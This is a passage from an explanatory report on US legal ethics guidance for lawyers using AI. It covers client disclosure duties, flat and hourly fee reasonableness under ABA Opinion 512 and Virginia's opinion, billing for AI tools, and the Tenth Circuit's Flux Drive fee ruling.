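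Both committees were judging the tools available at the time, which have improved a great deal since. By May 2026, the California text that Mohebbi and Brewer presented described AI tools as "becoming ubiquitous across legal services," though it did not impose a duty to use them. Failing to use AI will probably first count as a lapse on tasks where the software is cheap and its output is easy to check. If most firms use an AI search to double-check a stack of leases, a lawyer who skips it and misses a veto clause will struggle to defend the omission. For now, the ABA's committee expects lawyers at least to know which tools are relevant to their work, so that any decision not to use them is informed.

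### Telling the court is a separate duty

Under Opinion 512, lawyers' duty of candor to a court requires them to review AI output before submitting it and correct false citations, misstatements of law or fact, and misleading arguments. Whether they must also tell the judge that they used AI depends on the court. The Texas committee noted that the federal trial court for northern Texas has disclosure rules for briefs prepared with generative AI, while the federal appeals court above it declined to adopt a special rule.

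Since June 2026, a lawyer who signs a court paper in New York has certified that it contains no fabricated material. Legal AI Governance's *New York* notes that the statewide rule does not require lawyers to disclose AI use, but that many individual judges do. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* quotes a provision of California's Senate Bill 574 that bars court filings from containing any citation that a responsible attorney has not "personally read and verified," whether or not AI supplied the citation.

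Telling a judge about AI does not fulfill a lawyer's duty to tell the client, who may never read the filing. A lawyer must still follow a court's disclosure rule if the client has consented to the use of AI.

### States that ask for more

Florida, Texas and Oregon have addressed client disclosure in advisory opinions, and California did so in guidance that its State Bar replaced in May 2026. The Florida Bar issued Opinion 24-1 in January 2024, before the ABA issued Opinion 512. City News Miami's *Florida leads ethical AI adoption* quotes the Florida opinion's main recommendation on consent. The table compares these state texts with the narrower reading of Opinion 512.

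| Source | Before client information goes into a tool | For other uses |
|---|---|---|
| ABA | Informed consent if the tool is self-learning | Disclosure in the other five situations, and otherwise as the facts require |
| Florida | Informed consent recommended if an outside company's program would receive any confidential information | No general duty to disclose |
| California | Informed consent if the tool may pose material risks to confidentiality or security | The lawyer "must consider disclosure" |
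| Texas | The lawyer should consider explaining the risks, and needs consent if not reasonably satisfied that the tool is safe | No separate standard |
| Oregon | Informed consent for "open" tools that learn from what users enter, unless the lawyer removes sensitive details; sometimes even then | Disclosure if new technology departs materially from what the client expects |

Florida's confidentiality recommendation is broader than the ABA's guidance because it covers outside programs whether or not they learn from the leases. But it is a recommendation, while the ABA's committee used mandatory language for self-learning tools.

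California's position is harder to rank. In every representation that involves AI, its lawyers must consider disclosing how they will use it and its benefits and risks, but they can decide to say nothing. Where AI materially affects decisions, disclosure "may be appropriate," according to the text that Mohebbi and Brewer presented, while the ABA's committee would require consultation if the decision is significant. California's confidentiality standard is somewhat wider than the ABA's, since a tool can pose a material risk by storing documents insecurely even if it never learns from them.

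Texas asks for less, since Opinion 705 has no section on communicating with clients and discusses disclosure only in connection with confidential information. NWSidebar's *Oregon Issues Ethics Opinion on AI in Law Practice* (2025) found that Oregon's opinion added nothing new to the ABA's guidance. Oregon's list of factors is longer, though, and includes the risk of wrong information ending up in the lawyer's work. Arizona's best practices, as summarized in Justia's *AI and Attorney Ethics Rules*, call for disclosure only when the client needs to know about the AI to make an informed decision.

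The broadest advice came from the New York State Bar Association. In April 2024 its governing body approved a task force report that advises lawyers to tell clients when they use AI tools in their cases, even if none of the ABA's six situations applies. The association has since approved fuller guidance, *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which has a separate guideline on communication, disclosure and consent.

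Binding law has moved more slowly on disclosure. Colorado's amendments of January 2026 added no general duty to tell clients about AI use. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amended Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) includes a comment on communication that would have lawyers evaluate their obligations based on factors including the novelty of the technology and the client's sophistication. After two rounds of public comment, the bar reopened the proposals for comment until January 12, 2027, according to its *Public Comment* page. The state's Supreme Court would then have to adopt them.

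Senate Bill 574 takes effect sooner, on January 1, 2027. *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) lists the bill's duties for attorneys, and telling the client about AI is not among them. Attorneys must instead keep confidential and other nonpublic information out of generative AI systems, a ban that Farella Braun + Martel describe as covering public tools. If the ban has no exception for clients who agree, a California lawyer will no longer be allowed to paste the leases into a public chatbot with the client's informed consent, even though the state bar's guidance allows it.

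Florida may add a situation not on the ABA's list. A proposed opinion on AI agents recommends telling clients when they are communicating with an AI program and when an agent is recording their conversations with their lawyer, Robert (2026) reported on December 3 in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*. Lawyers should also warn clients that their own chats with an outside AI service may not be privileged, so an opponent in court might be able to obtain them. A committee of the bar's board was due to vote the following week, with a final vote likely in the spring.

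### Whether the duty fades as AI becomes ordinary

Lawyers do not ask permission to use a word processor or a research database, and Oregon's opinion treats both as "impliedly authorized," meaning that a client accepts them by hiring the lawyer. On this view, lawyers need to single out AI for mention only while it is new. The Oregon State Bar comes close to saying so in a footnote, suggesting that lawyers disclose AI in the engagement letter "so long as" its use is not common in the legal field. California's proposed comment lists novelty as a factor, which also implies that the duty to disclose may shrink with time. In *Supplemental Public Comment*, Morris (2026) supported applying existing duties to AI but asked California's drafters to clarify the communication standard.

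The objection is strong against a rule requiring lawyers to disclose all AI use. The Washington State Bar Association's *Advisory Opinion* (2025) defines AI broadly enough to include prediction software that has existed for years, and many research and document products now contain some AI. If lawyers had to disclose all of it, every client would get the same notice, and no client could learn from it whether anyone had read the leases.

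The argument from novelty is much weaker for the ABA's six situations, most of which do not depend on AI being new. A client who asks whether the lawyer used AI is entitled to a true answer however common AI becomes, and a contract term stays in force until the parties change it. The need for consent depends on what a tool does with client information, and such a duty can outlast novelty, as it did with email. Formal Opinion 477R (2017), issued long after email had become routine, allowed lawyers to use it for most client communications but required stronger protection for some sensitive information. If secure AI products replace those that learn from their users, lawyers will need consent less often because the risk has fallen. The ABA's committee noted that its conclusion on consent was based on the tools of 2024 and could change with the technology.

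The duty to discuss AI's effect on the fee also remains as long as the client would need that information to understand the price. It is less clear whether lawyers will still need to disclose AI's role in significant decisions. If software becomes better than lawyers at predicting verdicts, clients may expect their lawyers to rely on it and have more reason to ask about a prediction made without it. But a client deciding whether to settle would still benefit from knowing when the lawyer's advice differs from the software's estimate, or when the lawyer has no view apart from that estimate.

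The objection is strongest for clients who hire a lawyer for personal skill, because the duty to tell them about AI rests largely on what they expect. Once everyone assumes that leading lawyers draft with AI, hiring one no longer implies work done by hand. However, Oregon's main test depends on what the client expects, while its footnote concerns whether AI is common among lawyers. Clients' expectations change at different speeds. A company that buys legal work every month may already assume that its lawyers use AI, while a person hiring a divorce lawyer for the first time may expect that lawyer to read every page, even if no firm in town still works that way.

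## Whether a lawyer may charge the same fee for faster work

The two main opinions on what lawyers may charge for work that AI has shortened are the ABA's Formal Opinion 512 and Legal Ethics Opinion 1901, which the Supreme Court of Virginia approved on November 24, 2025. They agree about hourly bills but disagree about flat fees.

### Hourly bills cover only the time worked

In the ABA committee's example, a lawyer spends 15 minutes entering information into an AI tool, which drafts a pleading, the document that sets out a party's case. The lawyer may bill for those 15 minutes plus the time spent reviewing the draft. At $400 an hour, with a 45-minute review, the client owes $400. If the same pleading used to take six hours by hand, the client would have paid $2,400. The lawyer may not bill for the five hours saved.

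The Virginia court treated this as settled, and other authorities agree. The North Carolina State Bar's *2024 Formal Ethics Opinion 1* (2024) considers an estate planning lawyer who charges $300 an hour and now drafts a standard set of documents in one hour instead of three. The lawyer must bill $300 for documents that would once have cost $900. The Bar noted that the lawyer can still gain by doing more work for more clients. To earn the same $900 in three hours, the lawyer would need two more clients who want the documents.

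Bloomberg Government's *AI, Billing Emerge as Crossroads for Texas Law Firms and Clients* reports that Texas's ethics committee also barred lawyers from charging for time that AI saves, but gave them little guidance on how to account for AI on their bills. The State Bar of Wisconsin's *Does AI-Charged Practice Change Ethical Billing Practices?* concludes that using AI does not change ethical billing practices.

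What counts as an hour of work is less obvious when software does much of it. Under the California guidance that Mohebbi and Brewer presented, lawyers may bill for writing and refining prompts and for reviewing and editing the output, but the guidance does not list time when the software runs unattended. If a lawyer sets an AI agent to work on one client's contracts and meanwhile drafts a brief for another client, the older rule against double billing suggests that only the second client should pay for that time.

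### Where the ABA and Virginia disagree

The ABA's committee also applied the factors for a reasonable fee to flat and contingent fees. If an AI tool lets a lawyer finish "much more quickly," the committee wrote, it "may be unreasonable" to charge the same flat fee as without the tool. The Supreme Court of Virginia concluded that charging the same non-hourly fee is "not per se unreasonable."

Those two sentences are compatible, because a fee can be unreasonable in some cases but not all, and both bodies would consider other factors before deciding. But the two bodies differ in how much weight they give to time. Speed is the only reason the ABA's committee gave for doubting the fee. The Virginia court wrote that time should not be the "preeminent or determinative factor," and that those who hold contrary views fail to appreciate the value of new technology and how legal markets react to it.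 The court did not name the ABA, but the ABA holds the best-known contrary view.

Virginia's opinion is more than advisory, unlike the ABA's. In *Virginia’s New Ethics Guidance*, Bays told Oklahoma lawyers that the opinion applies only to lawyers in Virginia but called it a thoughtful discussion of long-standing principles.

### A $4,000 job that now takes two hours

In the lease example, the lawyer charges $400 an hour, and AI cuts the review from ten hours to two, including verification. Suppose the software company also charges the lawyer $100 to run the 40 leases through its product.

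| How the lawyer bills | The client pays | The lawyer keeps after paying for the tool | Per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly, before AI | $4,000 | $4,000 | $400 |
| Hourly, without the tool charge | $800 | $700 | $350 |
| Hourly, with the tool charge | $900 | $800 | $400 |
| Flat fee, unchanged | $4,000 | $3,900 | $1,950 |

The unchanged flat fee works out to $2,000 an hour before the cost of the AI tool, five times the lawyer's normal rate. A lawyer who bills by the hour and absorbs the tool's $100 cost earns less per hour than before using AI.

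Cutting the work by 80% surely counts as "much more quickly," so under Opinion 512 the lawyer would have to justify a $4,000 fee on other grounds, such as the amount at stake, the skill involved or what other firms charge.

The lawyer would be in a better position in Virginia, where the drop in hours alone would not make the fee unreasonable. The lawyer would still need to show that the fee was reasonable under all the factors and that the client had received an adequate explanation.

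Neither opinion establishes what percentage of time saved requires a lower fee, or whether $1,950 an hour is too much. A flat fee of $2,450 would divide the $3,100 net saving equally between lawyer and client and still earn the lawyer $1,175 an hour, but neither opinion requires that split or any other.

### What the Monfried case decided

The ABA's committee supported its warning about flat fees by quoting a Maryland disciplinary case, *Attorney Grievance Commission of Maryland v. William Michael Monfried* (Raker, 2002). In that case, the state's highest court, then called the Court of Appeals, said a fee is unreasonable if "little or no work was performed" for it.

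In August 1999, Mary Windsor paid Monfried a flat fee of $1,000 to represent her son Michael, who was in custody and faced losing his parole. Monfried agreed to visit Michael, get a hearing date and represent him at the hearing. He called the Parole Commission two or three times about a date, but he never visited Michael or told the family when the hearing would be. He missed the hearing because he was on vacation and moving his home and office. Michael had no lawyer at the hearing, which lasted an hour and 45 minutes. The authorities released him, but he lost credit toward his sentence.

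The court suspended Monfried indefinitely, for this and for neglecting another client, and ordered him to refund the $1,000 before applying for reinstatement. But it did not decide whether $1,000 was too much for the job. Raker thought it did not matter that the trial judge had not weighed the fee against the usual factors, since Monfried had not done what he promised. She wrote that the real complaint was that the fee was "unearned," and accepted that it "may have been reasonable" for the services the client was supposed to get.

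The case therefore gives weak support to the ABA's point. Monfried had not done the job, unlike a lawyer who delivers an accurate list of lease clauses after two hours. The other cases Raker cited also concerned lawyers who took money for little or no service, or who billed for work that they had not done or that was unrelated to the client's case. None of them involved a lawyer who finished the promised work unusually fast.

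*Monfried* would fit some misuse of AI well. If the buyer pays $4,000 for a lawyer's review and the lawyer forwards the software's list unread, the buyer has not received that review, and it shouldn't matter that the list is correct. Monfried told the court that he had "succeeded heroically" for Michael Windsor, who was released, but that did not save his fee.

The Daily Record (2025) reported in August that Maryland's ethics committees had issued no opinion on billing for AI, even though the ABA had relied on the state's case law.

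### Critics of the ABA's warning

Josten (2025), in *Is ABA Formal Opinion 512 off the mark?*, objected that the committee's position could lead to buyer's remorse. A client could agree to a $4,000 fee, get a good result, learn that the work took two hours and then ask for money back. In Josten's view, the committee assumed that when the lawyer and client set the price, they did not expect the lawyer to use AI. Josten would presume the opposite, because a lawyer with access to advanced tools should be using them.

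The worry about late challenges has some basis. According to a footnote in *Monfried*, Maryland's rule covers collecting an unreasonable fee as well as setting one. In a 1993 case that Raker discusses, nobody claimed that a lawyer's $500 fee was too high at the start, but the court found that all of it had become excessive because his mistakes cost the client at least that much. But a client who received a sound lease review on time has suffered no such loss and would find it much harder to argue that a fair price had become unfair.

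Josten's presumption suits experienced corporate clients better than people hiring a lawyer for the first time. As a simple precaution, Josten also suggested stating in the engagement letter that the firm intends to use the most advanced technology its lawyers can competently handle. That would answer much of the ABA's concern if the client also understands how the technology affects the hours worked. The committee's warning applies best to a lawyer who set a price before buying the software and never reconsidered that price.

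Josten also accused the committee of treating time as the measure of what legal work is worth. By that logic, a lawyer who takes five times as long to write a will by hand could justify a much larger fee for the same document. This overstates the committee's position, since it kept all the other factors and a slow lawyer's fee would still be compared with what other lawyers charge. But the criticism is fair when applied to the passage on flat fees, where the committee treats speed as a reason to doubt a price without explaining what might justify keeping it.

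LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* objects that the ABA committee penalizes efficiency. It quotes the lawyer Greg Siskind, who compares law firms to carmakers. Nobody expects the government to make a carmaker cut its prices after installing robots, because competition is supposed to do that, and Siskind asks why law should be different.

One objection to Siskind's comparison of lawyers with carmakers is that car buyers can judge what they are getting much better than most legal clients can. A carmaker also owes the buyer no duty of loyalty, and no general rule requires its prices to be reasonable. The comparison is more persuasive for large companies that invite several law firms to bid.

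LLRX also argues that the ABA's approach could hurt people who cannot afford a lawyer, because limits on flat fees would make small firms less willing to invest in AI that could help them serve these clients cheaply. Large firms, it says, could more easily absorb the cost. The incentive to invest matters, but it does not depend on keeping the whole saving. In North Carolina's example, the estate lawyer could cut the flat fee from $900 to $450 and still earn $450 an hour, up from $300. A lawyer who keeps the fee at $900 makes the documents no more affordable, unless competition later forces the price down.

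### Virginia's reasons for leaving the fee alone

The Supreme Court of Virginia based its position mainly on skill. It reasoned that AI can make a task faster to complete but require more skill, since the lawyer must know when to use a tool, how to instruct it and how to recognize its mistakes. The court also counted configuring AI systems for complex legal questions as part of the work's difficulty.

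This is convincing for work such as interpreting an oddly worded lease clause. But the court wrote only that the required skill "might actually increase," and for routine work it might not. Uploading 40 leases to a commercial product and asking for every clause that restricts a sale is not very difficult. As the products get easier to use and make fewer mistakes, lawyers will have to justify the price more by their legal judgment and less by their ability to operate the software.

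The court's second reason was results. If AI helps a lawyer get a better outcome for the client, a value-based fee can reflect that. In the lease example, the client receives the same list either way, so this factor gives no reason to raise or lower the fee. The factor would help the lawyer more if the software caught a clause that people reading by hand tend to miss. Even then, a client could ask how much of the improvement came from the lawyer and how much from software that any firm can buy.

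The court also wanted fees to reflect what lawyers invest in learning to use AI. Investment is not one of the eight factors, but the list is not exclusive, so a lawyer can probably raise it. This argument supports a temporary premium better than a permanent one. Suppose a lawyer spends $16,000 on training and setup and then saves eight hours on each lease review. If other paying work fills those hours at $400 each, the lawyer recovers the investment after five reviews, and the price of later reviews needs another justification.

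Finally, the court expected competition to pass some of the savings on to clients. It wrote that the market rate might drop over time, but that the rule should not make lawyers give up all the benefit while clients still receive value. If prices do fall, the customary-fee factor will lower what Virginia's lawyers can reasonably charge.

Competition can lower the customary fee only if clients know that the work has become cheaper to do. If every local firm adopts AI and keeps its old prices without telling clients, $4,000 remains the customary fee, and each firm can cite the others to defend it. Large companies have begun to ask their law firms about savings, but most individual clients are in no position to do so.

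### The duty to explain the fee

Virginia's opinion partly addresses that problem through the state's fee rule, which requires lawyers to explain their fees adequately to every client, not only new ones.

The Supreme Court of Virginia wrote that explaining the fee could be particularly important when a tool has greatly reduced the lawyer's time. The client may then need to hear how the lawyer's experience, technical skills or "other efficiencies" contribute to the value of the service. The opinion does not explicitly require the lawyer to mention AI or state the hours worked. A vague line about the firm's "experience and efficient systems" might seem to satisfy it without helping the client understand why two hours of work cost $4,000.

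A better explanation would tell the buyer that software does the first reading and a lawyer checks the results, that the work takes far less time than it used to, and that the fee reflects the size of the purchase and the firm's experience with leases. The buyer could then accept the price, bargain or try another firm. The ABA's committee reaches a similar result by requiring lawyers to disclose AI use that is relevant to the fee, so the two opinions are closer on disclosure than on price.

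An honest explanation also protects the lawyer. A lawyer who quotes $4,000 and says the job will take "about ten hours," knowing it will take two, risks violating the rule against dishonesty even if the fee is reasonable.

### Who pays for the software

The $100 tool charge raises a separate question, which the Virginia court did not address. The ABA's committee applied the older limits on expenses to AI and distinguished three situations:

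- **Overhead:** A grammar checker built into the firm's word processor is an office cost, which the lawyer should not bill separately unless the client has agreed otherwise.
- **A billable expense:** An outside company charges the firm each time it uses a product to review a large set of contracts for one client. The firm may ordinarily pass on what it actually paid.
- **A proprietary service:** A firm has spent heavily to build an unusual tool of its own. It may agree with the client in advance on a rate for using it, much as it agrees on legal fees. Without an agreement, it may only recover its costs, as with other in-house services.

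In the lease example, the lawyer pays $100 for this client's documents, so the charge is an expense and the hourly client can owe $900. But many firms buy AI by subscription. If a firm pays $1,200 a month and uses the product for 12 clients, each client's share is also $100, but the rules differ on whether the lawyer can bill it.

Under the Florida Bar's Opinion 24-1, a lawyer who cannot determine the actual cost of an AI subscription for a particular client must treat it as overhead instead of dividing the cost among clients. The California guidance that Mohebbi and Brewer presented also treats general-purpose subscriptions as overhead. It permits separate charges for products that bill by use and for custom tools built for one matter, but the fee agreement must disclose these charges, and any markup requires the client's informed written consent. The North Carolina State Bar is more permissive.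 With the client's consent, preferably in writing, a lawyer there may charge a general administrative fee that covers AI along with copies, printing and postage, as long as the amount is accurate and not clearly excessive.

A separate charge for software is harder to defend under a flat fee. If the lawyer keeps the $4,000 fee and adds $100 for the software, the client pays more than before AI for work that takes a fifth of the time. The ABA's committee warned against duplicate charges, and a client could reasonably assume that a fixed price for the review included the tools the lawyer needed.

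### Who pays for learning to use it

The ABA's committee does not let lawyers charge a client for learning a tool they will use regularly, because staying competent is their own responsibility. If a client asks for a particular product that the lawyer does not know, however, the lawyer may be able to bill for learning it, preferably under a written agreement made beforehand. Florida tells lawyers not to bill for reaching minimal competence with AI. Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI* reports that the New York State Bar Association has told lawyers not to charge for the time it takes to learn a new AI tool or the time the tool saves.

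The text the court approved in Virginia allows a non-hourly fee to reflect a lawyer's investment in AI expertise, but it does not let a lawyer put training hours on an hourly bill. A flat-fee client may therefore help pay for the training through the price, as customers of most businesses do, but an hourly client should not be billed for it. The text supports a narrower reading than the Daily Record's, which described the opinion as recognizing that the time, skill and effort of creating AI models "can be billable."

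### States between the two positions

Most of the other guidance on flat fees is less worried than the ABA's and less protective of the lawyer's price than Virginia's.

| Source | The same flat fee for faster work | What the client must hear or accept |
|---|---|---|
| ABA | May be unreasonable if the work is much faster | The basis of the fee, and AI's role if it is relevant to the fee |
| Florida | No specific warning; suggests flat or contingent fees that let both sides benefit | Any plan to charge the actual cost of AI, preferably in writing |
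| California | Lawyers may build the time savings into competitive flat rates | How the lawyer calculates fees and costs, and how far AI affects the rates |
| North Carolina | Allowed unless clearly excessive | The billing structure, to which the client must consent |
| Virginia | Not unreasonable in itself | An adequate explanation of the fee |

Florida comes closest to recommending that lawyers share the savings. It suggested flat and contingent fees as a way for efficiency to benefit "the lawyer and client alike," but it did not propose a formula, and a client whose fee stayed at $4,000 would save nothing. Under California's wording, lawyers who build time savings into "competitive rates" might lower their prices to win work, or keep them unchanged if no competitor has cut prices.

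North Carolina's position is close to Virginia's, partly because its fee rule is more lenient than the ABA's model rule. North Carolina forbids "clearly excessive" fees, as Florida does, while the ABA's model rule forbids unreasonable ones. Raker noted that Maryland had once used the "clearly excessive" test as well, and cited a South Dakota decision in which the court regarded the change to reasonableness as a stricter standard for lawyers who overcharge. A $4,000 fee for two hours' work might therefore be forbidden in one state and allowed in another, even if panels in both states agreed on every fact. The North Carolina State Bar also requires lawyers to involve the client when the decision to use AI calls for the client's input on fees.

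The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) concludes that AI creates no new ethical duties and lists reasonable fees among the existing ones. The opinion urges lawyers to be open with clients about AI so that they do not inflate their bills, according to Law360's *Ala. State Bar Sets Guidance For Atty AI Use, Billing*. A client who knows the lawyer used AI can at least question an hourly bill that seems to include too many hours, or ask for a lower flat fee next time.

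## A court asked to cut a legal bill because the lawyers used AI

On October 30, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, a federal court in Denver, considered whether to reduce a legal bill because the lawyers had used AI, and left the bill unchanged. The company that objected to the bill had sued the lawyers' client, and when that part of its suit failed, a Colorado law made it pay the client's legal fees. This is called fee-shifting, and it is an exception in the United States, where each side usually pays its own lawyers.

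### The lawsuit behind the bill

Flux Drive makes equipment that improves the efficiency of industrial motors. Writing for a three-judge panel, McHugh (2026) described the company's dispute in *Flux Drive Inc. v. Rong* (listed on the court's website as *Flux Drive v. Sparks*). Flux Drive and several related plaintiffs claimed that Michael Sparks, a senior design engineer living in Colorado, had passed their trade secrets to PRD Technologies, a Chinese company.

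They also sued John Rong, his wife Leigh Wang, and the couple's partnership, Zyrcon. Rong was an engineer who had been a go-between for PRD on an earlier project. The plaintiffs said he had approached Sparks for the secrets and sent him a services agreement with PRD. In March 2020, the couple and Zyrcon lent Sparks $23,000. Wang described the money as a bridge loan to cover a late payment from PRD, and Sparks repaid it in less than a month. Rong said he had only translated and helped the two sides communicate, as a favor to a friend at PRD.

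Rong and Wang, who lived in Illinois, asked the Colorado court to dismiss the claims against them for lack of personal jurisdiction, a court's power over a particular defendant. To keep them in the case, the plaintiffs had to connect the alleged theft to something the couple had done in or toward Colorado. According to IP Update's *Trade Secrets*, the appeals court accepted that they had directed some activity at the state but found that the plaintiffs had not tied their injuries to it. For instance, the plaintiffs had no evidence that the loan paid for equipment used in the alleged theft. The claims against the three defendants therefore ended before any court decided whether they had helped steal anything.

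Colorado law requires courts to award reasonable attorneys' fees when they dismiss certain injury claims on this kind of early motion, so the two sides can argue only about whether the law applies and what amount is reasonable. The trial court used the lodestar method, which multiplies a reasonable number of hours by a reasonable hourly rate. It reviewed the time records of the defendants' law firm, Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, and awarded the full $114,663.

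The court later awarded the defendants fees they incurred after their first request. Law360's *10th Circ. Backs Fee Award In Trade Secret Fight* puts the total at $183,000, which would make the second award about $68,000. The appeals court upheld the dismissal and both awards, according to Justia's *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit* (2026).

### Why the AI argument failed

Flux Drive objected that the defense lawyers had billed for routine tasks and that their use of AI should have lowered the bill (Colliander, 2026, *Krävde AI-rabatt på advokatnotan*). The defendants replied that their lawyers had checked all the AI-assisted research and that Flux Drive could not point to any inflated time entry or unnecessary task.

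McHugh agreed with the defendants. She accepted that AI and other digital research tools can reduce the hours a case takes, and therefore the fee, but noted that ethics rules require lawyers to verify the cases they cite. Flux Drive had to prove that the bill was inflated, and it offered no evidence that the use of AI made the hours the lawyers actually worked unreasonable.

A winning party that wants its fees repaid ordinarily has to document its hours and rates first. The Rong defendants had done so, and a general claim that AI makes legal work faster was not evidence that any particular entry was wrong.

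Flux Drive's argument also had a logical flaw, because the hours recorded under an hourly fee should already reflect any time AI saved. Suppose research that once took 20 hours now takes 12, and the invoice lists 12. Taking off more hours because the lawyers used AI would count the same saving twice. To justify a cut, Flux Drive needed to show either that the lawyers billed for time they had not worked, or that competent lawyers with the same tools would have needed less time.

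Christopher Ottele, a Brownstein partner who represented the defendants, told Reuters that the decision confirms AI does not replace lawyers' judgment. The ruling on the bill was narrower, and a challenger who can prove that AI should have shortened a task may still win.

### What a challenger would have to prove

Sometimes the invoice itself is enough. Sands Anderson's *Court Slashes Attorney Fees, Slams ChatGPT* describes a case in which a firm had billed 3.9 hours for a "three-page boilerplate complaint" and 27 hours for preparing disorganized declarations. Several people had also billed for reviewing the same records. The court cut both the firm's hours and its rates. It could do so without knowing what software the firm had used, because the time was out of proportion to the work. (The firm had brought up ChatGPT in its own fee application, and the court advised it to leave such references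 out of future ones.)

Proof that AI should have shortened a task is harder to get, because an invoice usually lists tasks and hours but not tools. If a firm bills six hours for drafting a motion, the most useful evidence would be its record of AI use. A log showing a complete draft at 9:10 a.m., followed by a nearly identical filing at 11:00, would make the six hours very hard to believe. But that log, if it exists, belongs to the opposing firm or its software provider. It may also reveal legal strategy that the firm can lawfully keep from an opponent, and judges are generally reluctant to let a fee dispute grow into a second lawsuit.

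Checking the records may cost more than it saves anyway. If Flux Drive had spent $30,000 on lawyers and an expert to obtain and interpret Brownstein's records and won a 10% cut in the first award, it would have saved $11,466.

Most challengers can more easily compare the winning firm's hours with those their own lawyers spent on the same motion. If the challenger's lawyers used AI and spent 40 hours while the winning firm spent 150, a judge might reasonably ask for an explanation. The comparison is rough because the two sides have different work to do, but it concerns this case rather than legal work in general.

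Courts could also reduce the problem by asking firms that apply for fees which tasks they did with AI. Firms that keep no such records would object to the extra paperwork, but they already record their time in six-minute or similar units, and only they know how they did the work.

### How far the decision binds other courts

The Tenth Circuit's web entry for the case, *Flux Drive, et al. v. Sparks, et al*, classifies the decision as a "Published Opinion," which makes it precedent. In March, the Tenth Circuit (2026) issued an unpublished order warning a litigant about apparent misuse of AI, but it stated that the order "is not binding precedent," apart from a few exceptions.

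*Flux Drive* therefore binds later panels of the Tenth Circuit and the federal trial courts below it, which sit in Colorado, Kansas, New Mexico, Oklahoma, Utah and Wyoming. Federal courts elsewhere may follow it but do not have to. Colorado's state courts can also read the state's fee statute differently, because federal rulings on state law do not bind them.

Those courts have to follow only a fairly narrow rule, that a party that offers no evidence cannot get a fee reduced just because the winning lawyers used AI. McHugh's remark that AI can reduce hours is useful to future challengers, but it probably carries less weight because the court did not need it to reach its result. Appeals courts tend to defer to trial judges on the size of a fee, so they could well also uphold a judge who found from good evidence that AI should have halved the research time and who cut the award to match.

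### Why the client's position is different

The decision settled what a losing opponent had to pay, not what Brownstein could charge its own clients. The two are easy to confuse. For example, the summary line of Colliander's article says the court placed the burden of proof on the client, even though the clients won.

A client has rights that Flux Drive lacked. Under the duty to communicate, a firm must answer a client who asks how it used AI, and the client can usually see the firm's file. The client can also enforce the fee agreement. If a firm promised a 15% discount on AI-assisted work, it would owe the client that discount regardless of what a court decided an opponent should pay. Some large companies now push for such terms.

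The burden of proof may also differ, because American courts often require a lawyer in a fee dispute with a client to show that the fee is fair. The lack of evidence that defeated Flux Drive could help a client in such a dispute, since a firm with no record of how it did the work might struggle to justify the hours.

The Rong defendants were asking the court to make somebody else pay the bill, so they had an interest in defending every hour on it. Their support is therefore weak evidence that a paying client would have accepted the bill.

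### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Colliander noted that the lawyer Michael Berman, on his blog, connected McHugh's point about verification to a similar argument by the legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj. Yuvaraj calls it the verification-value paradox. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) quotes his argument that gains in efficiency from AI "will be met by a correspondingly greater imperative to manually verify" its output. Once lawyers count the time spent checking, the net benefit may be negligible in many legal settings. According to eDiscovery Today's *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2026), Yuvaraj sees checking as the bottleneck in serious legal work, however fast AI can produce text.

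The time saved is the hours the task would take by hand minus the hours spent getting and verifying the AI output. A hypothetical research memo shows how much the savings depend on verification time.

| Step | By hand | AI, checking the cases it cites | AI, also repeating the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding cases | 4 hours | 0.5 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Reading them | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
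| Writing or correcting the memo | 2 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Total | 10 hours | 5.5 hours | 9.5 hours |

AI saves 4.5 hours if the lawyer reads every case the software cites, but only half an hour if the lawyer also repeats the search in case the software missed something. In the lease review, reading all 40 leases for missed clauses would cancel the saving.

Yuvaraj's conclusion therefore depends on what lawyers must check. Confirming that a cited case exists is quick, and software can do much of it. Confirming that the case supports the argument means reading it, but careful lawyers had to do that before AI, so only part of the checking is extra work. Looking for what the software left out takes the most effort. A lawyer who has tested a tool thoroughly may be able to skip most of that search, and this should become more common as the tools improve. The paradox is strongest when a lawyer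 uses a new or unreliable tool on work where one omission could lose the case.

In the article, Leigh Vickery of the legal services company Level Legal distinguishes low-stakes tasks, where verification is cheap, from core legal work, where it is expensive. People ask Vickery every few weeks when AI will take 20% off their legal bills. In the memo example, AI would take off 45% if the lawyer trusts the search and 5% if not.

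Courts can also require lawyers to check AI output, however good the software becomes. Less than four weeks after *Flux Drive*, Henderson (2026) reported in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that the Tenth Circuit had adopted a rule requiring human review of all court filings that use AI. The proposed version required lawyers to certify that a person had checked every citation, quotation and piece of legal analysis. The court had already punished a lawyer who did not check. In a ruling quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors*, Judge Hartz called confirming that cited cases exist and are described accurately "an attorney's fundamental duty to the court." An opponent in the Tenth Circuit will now find it very difficult to argue that time spent on these checks was unnecessary.

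Yuvaraj subtitled the paper a "normative critique" because it concerns what lawyers ought to do. Showing how much time they save when they do it would require timing real work. Practitioners' own estimates can be high. In The Next Web's *The lawyer who won a $6 million verdict against Meta*, the trial lawyer Mark Lanier says that AI let him do 30 hours of work in 10. That would be a saving of two-thirds, but it is one lawyer's impression, formed during a trial in which his team spent thousands of hours on an AI platform. His estimate also conflicts less with Yuvaraj's argument than it first appears to, because Lanier reviewed the team's output before court each morning and says he does not use AI unsupervised to write briefs or do legal research, the tasks that need the most checking.

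The same article cites legal analyst Damien Charlotin's database of more than 1,300 cases worldwide in which AI-generated filings contained invented citations. By late 2025, reports were arriving at two or three a day, up from about two a week at the start of the year. These cases show that many people don't check what AI writes, so a claim of time saved means little until one knows what the lawyer checked. The database leaves out filings that used AI without trouble, so it can't be used to calculate how often AI makes mistakes.

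### Judges in Ontario and England

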